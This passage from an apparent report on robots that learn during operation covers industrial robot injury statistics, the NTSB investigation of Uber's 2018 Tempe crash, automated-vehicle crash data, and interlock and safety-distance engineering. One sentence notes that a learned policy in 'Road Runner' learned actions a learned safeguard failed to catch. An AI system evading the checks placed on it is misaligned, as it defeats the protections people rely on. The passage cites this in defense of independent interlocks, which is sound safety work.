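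The Michigan case resembles four earlier deaths in Japan, which Sanderson and colleagues also describe. In one, a repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running. In another, a worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. Unauthorized entry was much less common among nonfatal injuries. In surveys cited by CDC, it accounted for 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden, while programming and repair accounted for the largest share in both countries. Most of the injured people presumably had permission to be near the robot, as a supervisor does during training, so stricter entry rules would not have protected them.

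The CDC called the Michigan death the first documented robot death in the United States, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept running, and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

### Programmers, maintenance staff, operators and co-workers

Most of the records identify the task more clearly than the person's job. An operator who clears a jam may be counted as doing maintenance, so Layne's 24 maintenance deaths may include operators. The table gives an example and the best available count for each group.

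| Person hurt | Example | Best available count |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The robot made an unexpected movement during programming (OSHA) | 15 of 36 Swedish accidents, which also include repair and set-up |
| Maintenance worker | A co-worker accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand (OSHA) | 56 Ohio claims by machinery mechanics |
| Outside service worker | Cleaning a sensor caused the robot to resume its program (OSHA) | None |
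| Line operator | The Michigan death (Sanderson and colleagues) | 123 Ohio claims by welders and similar trades, the largest group |
| Co-worker | Someone started a welding robot while another worker was still inside its work area, in Japan (Sanderson and colleagues) | 108 Ohio claims by laborers and material movers, and 22 by cleaners |

Programmers are not among the ten most common occupations in the Ohio claims, but this doesn't mean that programming is safe. There are few programmers compared with welders, other workers also adjust programs, and the occupation is unknown for 22% of the claims.

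Cleaners and material movers are the workers in these records who most resemble the bystanders in online training, because many of them work near robots without controlling them. Their claims show that people around robots get hurt, as operators do, but the published counts don't separate a cleaner hit by a robot from one who slipped beside it.

Temporary workers filed at least a tenth of the Ohio claims. Staffing agencies employed them, so the researchers had to class these 114 claims under services, although 98 of the workers were in factories. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often don't know the workplace and have had too little safety training. A learning robot would make this worse, because a temporary worker who arrives midway through its training has no earlier experience of how it behaves.

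In several of these accidents, someone other than the injured person set the robot moving. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behavior, but that category includes such cases, so the unsafe behavior was not always the injured person's. By contrast, the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011), whose text dates from the 1990s, cites Japanese investigations that attributed more than half of robot accidents to faults in the control electronics and less than 20% to human error.

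Older electronics probably account for some of this difference, and the rest may come from how investigators classify causes. If a worker reaches toward a stopped robot and it restarts, one investigator may blame the worker for reaching in and another may blame the control system for allowing the restart. With a learning robot, the investigator also has to consider the policy, its training data and the supervisor who supplied that data. The supervisor's error is likely to be the easiest to see.

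### What the Ohio claims cost

The 1,076 claims cost $8.3 million over 20 years, or about $415,000 a year. Half the claims cost $532 or less. The 159 lost-time claims, in which a worker missed at least eight days of work, made up 15% of claims and 91% of the cost.

| Outcome | Claims | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care only, at most 7 days off | 917 | $748,452 | $816 |
| Temporarily unable to work | 70 | $1,639,278 | $23,418 |
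| Permanent partial disability | 35 | $280,245 | $8,007 |
| Permanent partial disability and temporarily unable to work | 35 | $1,321,680 | $37,762 |
| Permanently unable to do any work | 6 | $4,066,419 | $677,737 |
| Death | 1 | $154,863 | $154,863 |
| Lost time, outcome unknown | 12 | $94,077 | $7,840 |

Injuries to six people account for almost half the cost. One more such injury would have cost more than a year and a half of average claims. An owner with a few robots could go ten years without a serious claim and wrongly conclude that the risk was negligible.

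The amounts are also a poor measure of the harm people suffered. The one death cost less than a quarter as much as the average permanent total disability, because a person who survives may need care and income for decades. A permanent partial disability without a long absence from work cost $8,007 on average, although this category can include injuries as serious as losing the sight in one eye.

Claims costs cover medical care, partial replacement of wages and money set aside for future payments. They leave out pain and, even in serious cases, part of the lost income. Workers with medical-only claims get no wage replacement. A worker who earns $200 a day and misses five days loses $1,000, more than the average medical cost of such a claim, unless the employer offers sick pay. Workers generally can't sue their employer for these losses.

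The claims also leave out some of the owner's costs, such as a damaged gripper, a spoiled batch, a stopped line and a replacement worker, which the compensation fund doesn't cover. A developer who used the Ohio average of $7,718 as the price of an accident would therefore underestimate what both the worker and the owner lose. The researchers did not adjust the figures for inflation, so the older claims look cheaper than they were.

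Much of the cost came from injuries in which no robot hit anyone. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58% of the claims but only 41% of the cost, while falls, slips and trips made up 11% of the claims and 30% of the cost. Five falls in construction cost about $1.27 million. In at least 202 of the claims, the robot's power was off, so a better control policy could not have prevented the injury by moving the robot differently.

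Overexertion made up another 21% of the claims and 27% of the cost. This category includes strains from lifting robot parts and from repeatedly loading and unloading the robot during routine work. People who reset heavy objects for hundreds of training attempts could be strained in the same way without the robot touching them, and a developer who counts only collisions would miss these injuries.

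### Why the claims fell

Robot-related compensation claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Lost-time claims fell by 61%, and medical-only claims by 48%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better technology and the safety standards published from 2006 onward contributed to the decline. This is plausible because the standards led manufacturers to consider safety when designing and installing robots, and serious claims fell more than minor ones.

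But a falling count is weak evidence for any particular cause. The researchers did not have a reliable employee count for every employer, so they could not calculate rates. A shrinking workforce or a large firm's decision to insure itself would also reduce the number of claims. Claims classed under manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but that comparison uses only the first and last years of the data, and the pandemic stopped many production lines in 2020.

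Factories might also have moved dangerous work to agency staff, whose claims appear under services. That can't explain much of the decline, because service-sector claims rose only from 6 to 8, a change that could easily be due to chance. Comparing the robot claims with claims involving other machines in the same factories would better test whether robot standards caused the decline. If both fell by half, the standards were probably not the main reason.

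Suresh and colleagues coded 76% of the claims as "collaborative", but this figure does not measure the danger of sharing a space with a robot, let alone one that is learning. They applied the label to applications such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, all of which conventional robots also do, so it does not show that the injuries involved modern robots designed to work beside people. The claims go back to 2001, while the standards for collaborative arms that the researchers mention date from 2012 and 2016. They could identify only 31% of the claims as involving a robot without a cage, and for 55% they could not tell.

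### Fewer injuries overall, but for whom?

A collection of robot accidents can't include the injuries that robots prevented, such as back strains from heavy lifting that a robot now does. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) estimated this effect by comparing injury rates in US local labor markets with more and fewer robots. Markets with one standard deviation more exposure to robots had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024), which summarizes the study, gives a reduction of 1.75 per 100 workers in manufacturing and estimated savings of $1.69 billion a year.

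The effect seems too large to come only from robots taking over dangerous tasks. One standard deviation was 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, so simple division gives about nine injuries prevented per robot each year. That figure is probably too high, because the study measured robots against all the workers in an area but injuries at particular workplaces, and factories have more robots per worker than the area as a whole. Even so, areas that adopt robots may also change in other ways that reduce injuries, such as moving people into less physical jobs, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

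Gihleb and colleagues also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure was associated with 10.5% more deaths from drugs or alcohol and 14.9% more days of poor mental health. They think pressure and fear in the job market may be responsible. In Germany, robot exposure was associated with less physically demanding work and 5% less disability, with no significant effect on mental health. So workers who keep their jobs may get safer work while others nearby suffer a different kind of harm, and this seems to depend on the country as well as the robots.

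The mix of injuries can also change within one company. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes a comparison between Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, and the increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day. At these rates, if a conventional warehouse had 10 severe injuries and 40 others in a year, a robotic one would have 6 severe injuries and about 71 others. Whether that is an improvement depends on how you weigh a broken leg against several strained shoulders, and different workers may suffer them.

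Other figures on injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses conflict. According to OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*, a union coalition calculated that these sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than the company's other sites. Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable and lost-time injuries in 2022. The figures cover different years and may use different definitions of a serious injury, and both the unions and Amazon have an interest in the result. Neither comparison separates the effect of the robots from the effect of the pace of work that managers set around them.

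A robot that learns to pack heavy boxes could spare a whole shift of packers from back pain and still injure the person who trains it. An owner who looks only at the site's total injury rate would see an improvement, and might not notice that the people being injured were now the supervisor, the cleaners and the agency staff.

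## Investigations of crashes during road testing

Crash investigators can often find out what a test car's software was doing just before a crash, because the car records what its sensors detect and how its software responds. Workplace injury records rarely include such information about robots. On March 18, 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

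Uber's test Volvos all ran the same software, and the company used data from the drives to improve later versions, but the car didn't learn as it drove. The safety drivers contributed by taking over and by marking unusual events on a tablet. Self-driving cars don't normally change their policy on the road, so they are examples of online training only in the wider sense that includes changes between runs.

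### The last six seconds

Just before 10 p.m., the modified Volvo SUV was traveling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a lit road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person inside. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
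| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects her; Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.8 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | The car does not brake for her |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | The car does not brake for her |
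| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The software recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

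The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. With only one position to go on, it usually predicted that she would stay still. If a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would follow her lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

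Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began. If braking within those limits still couldn't prevent the collision after one second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard to make a collision less severe.

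When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact. A rough calculation suggests that, without the delay, braking at 7 meters per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph if the brakes had reached that strength immediately. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would still have been roughly 30 to 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the build-up limit.

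The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory system active. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the system's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the crash with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

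Like an interlock, the car's factory automatic braking works separately from the driving policy. Uber turned it off without fully replacing it, which left the supervisor as the main safeguard. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to resolve conflicts over control of the brakes, so the technical obstacles were real but could be solved.

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the bottom of the center console. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. To stop before hitting her, the driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend. The two average takeover times in Liang and colleagues' review fall on either side of 1.9 seconds, so an attentive driver might still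 have hit Herzberg, but probably at a lower speed.

### The probable cause and the contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and inadequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

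Uber's testing division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager responsible only for safety. It used motorized dummies to train its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, yet the software it tested on city streets wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers.

A camera in each car recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 still found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

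Until the fall of 2017, a second employee had ridden in each car to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed its staff to put more test cars on the road. Pedestrians, who probably didn't know about the second employee, lost the protection of someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. Because the driver now had to record events too, they sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

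Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away. The median also had a brick design that looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

### What happened to each party

Herzberg died at the scene, and Uber settled with her family soon afterwards (Fortune, 2019). In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, say the settlement took ten days. They argue that Uber wanted to avoid disclosing evidence in a lawsuit, but the lawyers had an interest in shifting blame to the company.

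Uber faced no criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before, so it passed the case to a neighboring county. The prosecutor there, Polk (2019), wrote a short letter concluding that there was no basis for criminal liability for Uber, but did not explain her legal reasoning. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would have seen.

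Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the felony could become a misdemeanor. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. She had already lost her job when Uber closed its Tempe operation.

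Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Twenty months later, when the NTSB adopted its report, the state still had no approval process for tests with a driver in the car, so another developer could have tested there as Uber had.

### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold a human responsible who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In describing her work, EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, explains that the nearest operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

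Vasquez's conduct fits this description only partly, because she had direct control of the car. She could have overridden the software at once by braking, steering or accelerating. Uber had trained her to do this and had forbidden her to use a phone.

Her lawyers dispute what she was looking at. Records show that her account streamed a television show throughout the drive. The lawyers said it was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at work messages on a company phone on her knee. But she had told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, the company phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the tablet. The tablet's data show that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes. If the lawyers are right, her distraction was work-related, but she still wasn't watching the road.

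Uber, not Vasquez, chose to switch off the factory braking, delay the software's braking and have her work alone. Kratter and Morrison say that she didn't know Uber had disabled the Volvo system or that its software couldn't anticipate jaywalkers. The NTSB found that she understood how the automated system worked, which casts some doubt on this claim but doesn't disprove it. When Uber removed the other employee, it gave Vasquez the second job of recording events, but at the sentencing a prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", to watch the road.

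It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible, since an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the car's factory braking system probably would have too, and only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Elish's concept therefore describes the punishment better than it describes the investigation, which identified failures by the driver, the company, the pedestrian and the state.

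Customers can also face criminal charges. In December 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of someone using a partly automated driving system.

### Three ways of putting the software on the road

Vasquez was a paid employee in a test fleet. Many more people now share the road with automated cars, which are supervised in different ways.

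| Kind of operation | Who can intervene | What that person gets | Who else is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fleet | A safety driver | Wages | Other road users |
| Driver assistance in a customer's car | The customer, in the driver's seat | Use of the system | Passengers and other road users |
| Driverless service | Sometimes a remote operator | Wages | Passengers and other road users |

Avride's test fleet in Texas shows that crashes still happen with a safety monitor present. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Each car had a monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Some cars changed lanes into other vehicles, and others failed to stop for vehicles ahead.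 One crash caused a minor injury. The count leaves out crashes that the monitors prevented, so it doesn't measure how much they helped. Avride says that its incidents per mile have steadily fallen. In August, it recalled 223 vehicles to replace their software.

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require the driver to watch the road constantly. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found from federal data that Tesla reported 236 crashes involving these systems in July 2026, its highest monthly total, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. In one, a Tesla carrying a rideshare passenger in Maryland turned left in front of a motorcycle, and the passenger and both people on the motorcycle died.

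People can be exposed to the risk even at home. In June 2026, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reported more deaths from federal records.

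Remote operators have also been involved in some crashes of Tesla's robotaxis. In Houston, a Model Y stopped on a dead-end street, and a remote operator took over, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, this was the first crash for which Tesla listed a remote driver on the federal form, but two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, had also involved remote intervention. Like Ultra's remote staff, these operators are not at risk themselves. Tesla's newer Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

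### Why these counts don't give a crash rate

Tesla's monthly crash reports rose by 75% between March and July 2026, but the counts alone don't show whether crashes per mile rose or fell. The rate fell by about 13% if customers drove twice as many miles with the systems in July as in March, but rose by 46% if they drove only 20% more.

Total mileage isn't enough either, because some roads are harder than others. Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's blog post, points out that the share of miles driven off the highway in Tesla's Full Self-Driving reports rose from 36% to 42% within a year. If the software had four crashes per million miles off the highway and one per million on it, this shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 9%.

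Motorhead also counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, far more than a year earlier. The count appears to cover all of Tesla's driver assistance, but the mileage shares are for Full Self-Driving alone, so dividing one by the other would mix two systems. Airbag crashes are still a better measure than all reported crashes because they leave out most trivial ones.

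The events counted as crashes also vary. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that this was reported to the federal government as a crash with a minor injury. It counts as one crash in a total, as the Maryland crash does. For driver assistance, companies must also report crashes in which the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the human may already have taken over.

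In its reports on the four fatal July crashes, Tesla withheld the description of events, the software version, and whether the system was on a road it was designed for. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the reports whether the crashes followed a particular update or whether the drivers tried to intervene. The software version matters especially when a machine's policy changes between runs, because a safe record with one version may not apply to the next.

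Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Fortune reported in November. This mileage-based comparison is much better evidence about safety than Tesla's monthly totals, although Waymo did the analysis itself.

Researchers at Hunter College reached a less favorable conclusion. Walford reports that they found Waymo's rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and more than three times as high in the San Francisco Bay Area. Both results could be correct, because Hunter College looked only at the worst crashes and compared Waymo's cars with professional drivers in a different city, where traffic may be slower. Serious crashes are also so rare that chance can greatly affect the rates. If a company has ten,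 its long-run average over the same mileage could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18.

Waymo's comparison covers driverless operation, so it leaves out the risk people bore while safety drivers were still helping to develop the software. Injury figures also leave out other burdens on the public. In December 2025, a power outage stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars, and NHTSA has told the industry to stop obstructing emergency crews.

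### What an investigation adds

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. This record gave little sign that the software couldn't predict the path of a pedestrian in the middle of the road, and anyone who looked only at the record might have concluded that other drivers were the main problem.

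The NTSB could find that weakness because it had second-by-second data, video, phone records and interviews, and could ask for simulations of what would have happened with different safeguards. It depended on Uber for much of the data, but checked the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders. An investigation this detailed can explain one crash well, but it can't show how often similar crashes happen. The NTSB also does not assign blame or decide who is liable, and US law prevents people from using its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

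### Which recommendations led to changes

The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash. Its later list, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, includes closures up to September 2024 and gives closing dates for two of the six.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before road tests | NHTSA | No closing date; submission still voluntary |
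| Evaluate these assessments, including how developers monitor drivers | NHTSA | No closing date; NHTSA does not evaluate them |
| Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers | Arizona | No separate closing date |
| Have experts evaluate applications before granting permits | Arizona | No separate closing date |
| Tell other states about the crash and encourage similar rules | The association of state motor vehicle agencies | Closed December 2020 |
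| Finish setting up a system for managing safety | Uber | Closed April 2024 |

A recommendation can be closed without being carried out. By April 2024, another developer had bought Uber's testing division. The NTSB notes that many states still have no specific safety requirements for testing, so the association's efforts had limited effect.

Uber made its clearest changes before the NTSB published its recommendations. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania had issued testing guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. For tests above 25 mph, it calls for a second person in the front seat or extra training for a single driver. Pennsylvania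 doesn't require developers to apply for a permit, but by late 2019 all six testing there had obtained one and kept two people in the car.

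## Commissioning and interlocks in industrial practice

When Uber resumed testing after the Tempe crash, it drove slowly on a short loop and left the manufacturer's braking system on. Factories take similar precautions before a new robot does any work. An installer assesses the risks, tests the robot and its safeguards, and hands it over with records that an inspector can check later. Most of this also suits a robot that learns on the job, but training changes how the robot moves, and the tests cover only how it moved on the day it was tested.

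### From risk assessment to handover

Three parties share responsibility for a conventional robot. The manufacturer builds the arm and supplies instructions for running it safely. The integrator, often a specialist contractor, turns the arm into a working robot cell by adding a gripper, sensors, fences and other machines. The employer runs the cell and must keep the workplace safe. According to OSHA, an employer that does its own integration also takes on the integrator's duties.

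The integrator begins with a risk assessment, preferably with help from the workers who will use the cell. The team lists every task that people will do there, even changing a lamp above the robot, and then the hazards of each task. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, score each hazard by how bad the injury could be, how often and how long people face it, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid it. If the risk is too high, the team adds a safeguard and scores the hazard again, because a safeguard can create a hazard of its own, as the steel pole in the Michigan plant did.

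At the packing line, two of the four scores are fairly easy to set before training starts. Somebody reaches toward the box after every attempt, and the limits on the arm's speed and force indicate how bad an injury could be. The other two scores, for how likely a hazardous movement is and whether the person could avoid it, depend on how the policy moves the arm, and the policy will have changed several times by the end of the first hour. A cautious assessor would assume that a hazardous movement will happen and that the person won't see it coming, then concentrate on making contact rarer and gentler.

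The next step is the factory acceptance test, in which the buyer watches the cell run at the integrator's premises before delivery. If the design allows the robot to touch people, OSHA expects someone to have measured the force and pressure of each likely contact before this test. The site acceptance test then checks the cell with the site's power supply, surroundings and neighboring machines. Even identical cells need separate risk assessments, because one may stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway.

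Technicians also measure how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels before stopping. The results determine how far away the sensors have to be. Finally, they record a checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from the safety settings, such as speed limits and forbidden zones. If anyone alters a setting, the code changes, so an inspector can check for tampering in a few seconds.

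| Step | Who is responsible | What online training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Integrator, with the employer and workers | Nobody knows how likely a bad movement is |
| Factory acceptance test | Integrator; the buyer checks | Covers only the first version of the policy |
| Site acceptance test | Integrator; the employer verifies | Task results apply only to the version on test |
| Stopping test | Integrator at first, then the employer | Stays valid if it used the highest speed and load the controller allows |
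| Checksum of safety settings | Integrator records it; the employer compares it | Stays the same even when the policy changes |
| Handover and training | Integrator, or the employer if the integrator doesn't do it | Workers' knowledge of the robot's habits goes out of date |

At handover, the integrator gives the employer the risk assessment and explains it to the workers. OSHA warns employers not to simply trust the integrator. An integrator's project manager told the Association for Advancing Automation that customers should complete their own assessment at this point, but that smaller firms often skip it.

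None of these steps covers a developer that keeps changing the policy after the handover, as Ultra does with its warehouse robots. Such a developer is doing part of the integrator's job and should take on the duties that go with it, by the same logic that applies to in-house integration.

### Teaching at 250 millimeters a second

Conventional robots also learn their tasks from people. A programmer stands inside the cell with a handheld controller, the teach pendant, and moves the arm through positions that the robot stores. The fence no longer protects the programmer, so other rules apply in this mode. No part of the robot may move faster than 250 millimeters a second. The robot can move only while the programmer holds the enabling device in its middle position. The pendant also gives the programmer sole control, so nobody outside the cell can start the robot from another panel.

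The speed limit matters because the distance an arm travels before it stops is roughly its speed multiplied by the time the person and the brakes take:

$$0.25\text{ m/s}\times0.5\text{ s}=125\text{ mm}\qquad\text{and}\qquad2\text{ m/s}\times0.5\text{ s}=1\text{ m}.$$

A programmer can often lean out of the way of an arm that goes 125 millimeters too far, but not one that goes a meter too far. These figures slightly overstate the distance because the arm slows down while it brakes. But half a second is fast for a person. In the Japanese experiment that Helander and colleagues cited, the average person took slightly longer just to press a button, and a slow person would have taken 1.42 seconds. In that time an arm moves 355 millimeters at the teaching limit and 2.8 meters at the higher speed. The enabling device probably shortens the reaction, because a startled person who lets go or clenches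 will stop the robot without having to find a button.

The speed limit has an exception for what OSHA's glossary calls "attended program verification", in which a person inside the robot's space watches it run the task at full speed. A supervisor in online training does something similar, but the programmer has normally seen the same program run slowly first.

Some online training could take place under teaching-mode rules, which limit the arm's speed to 250 millimeters a second. Johannsmeier and Narang's arm moved at no more than 100 millimeters a second, but Luo and colleagues' robot could not have whipped a block out of a Jenga tower even at the limit. Training also takes longer at low speed. A packing attempt with 4 meters of arm movement takes 16 seconds at the limit, compared with 2 seconds at 2 meters a second. And a chain that hangs still from a slow gripper may swing from a fast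 one, so the developer would have to test the policy again at full speed with everyone outside the cell.

Sole control prevents someone at another panel from starting the arm, but a server could still replace the policy while the programmer is inside the cell. A sensible additional rule would hold back every update until the cell is empty.

### How far away a sensor has to be

Where a fence would get in the way, a scanner or camera can monitor the area around the robot and stop it when somebody comes close. The boundary has to be far enough out for the robot to stop before the person gets there. The formula comes from ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning safeguards:

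$$S=(K\times T)+D_{DT}+Z.$$

$S$ is the distance between the boundary and the nearest point the robot can reach. $K$ is walking speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimeters a second, and $T$ is the total time from detecting the person to stopping the machine. $D_{DT}$ is how far someone can reach through the boundary before the sensor reliably detects them. $Z$ is a margin for measurement errors and for the size of the smallest object the sensor can detect.

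DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calculates the safety distance for an example camera mounted above a robot. The system takes 0.3 seconds to respond, during which a person walks 480 millimeters. The camera can detect an upper arm but may miss a forearm and hand, which adds 388 millimeters. Margins add another 105, bringing the safety distance to 973 millimeters. With a coarser sensor that can't reliably detect an arm, the person might reach in up to the shoulder, so the distance rises to 1,450 or 1,580 millimeters, depending on the sensor.

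A coarser sensor requires more floor space around the robot. If the robot can reach 1 meter in every direction, the better camera needs a circle of about 12 square meters and the coarsest sensor needs 21. A larger circle also causes more stops, because more people cross its edge on their way elsewhere.

Training can increase $T$, because policies trained with HIL-SERL learn to move fast and a faster arm generally takes longer to stop. Each extra tenth of a second adds 160 millimeters to the required distance. If the response time in the German example rose from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the boundary would need to be 1,293 millimeters away, and somebody relying on the original 973 could reach the arm while it was still moving. The employer can avoid this by measuring the stopping time at the highest speed and heaviest load that the safety controller permits, instead of at the speed the first policy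 used.

A sensor like this could also make resets safer when they are too frequent to lock off the power each time, as in the Jenga training. OSHA describes an alternative, the safety-rated monitored stop, in which the motors keep their power but a safety function checks that the arm is still and stops it at once if it moves. The robot may restart by itself only after the sensors confirm that everyone has left. If the person resetting the tower had to step back 973 millimeters and return each time at the standard's walking speed, the session's 500 resets would take about ten extra minutes, which seems worthwhile to keep hands away from a moving arm.

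### Why the interlock has to be separate

An interlock should not depend on the learned policy. OSHA applies this principle to limiting devices, which keep an arm within a set space. It defines them as working independently of both the robot's control program and the task program.

If a safeguard and the policy share a camera, both can fail together. A policy can also learn actions that a learned safeguard fails to catch, as happened in Road Runner. A separate safeguard is also much easier to test. An engineer can open a gate and check whether the arm stops, but cannot test a neural network on every scene it might encounter.

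*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University, shows why a learned safeguard should not replace an interlock. It keeps a task policy fixed and adds a second learned program that checks every action before the robot carries it out. The program allows low-risk actions, adjusts moderately risky ones, and takes over when a collision looks likely. In a simulated reaching task, the share of attempts with a collision fell from 70% to zero, though with only 100 attempts the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. In two navigation mazes, it fell only from 58.7% to 29.0% and from 65.3% to 41.3%. The program would be useful as an extra layer in front of a gate switch, but it kept learning during operation, so a test of it would go out of date just as a test of a policy that is still learning would.

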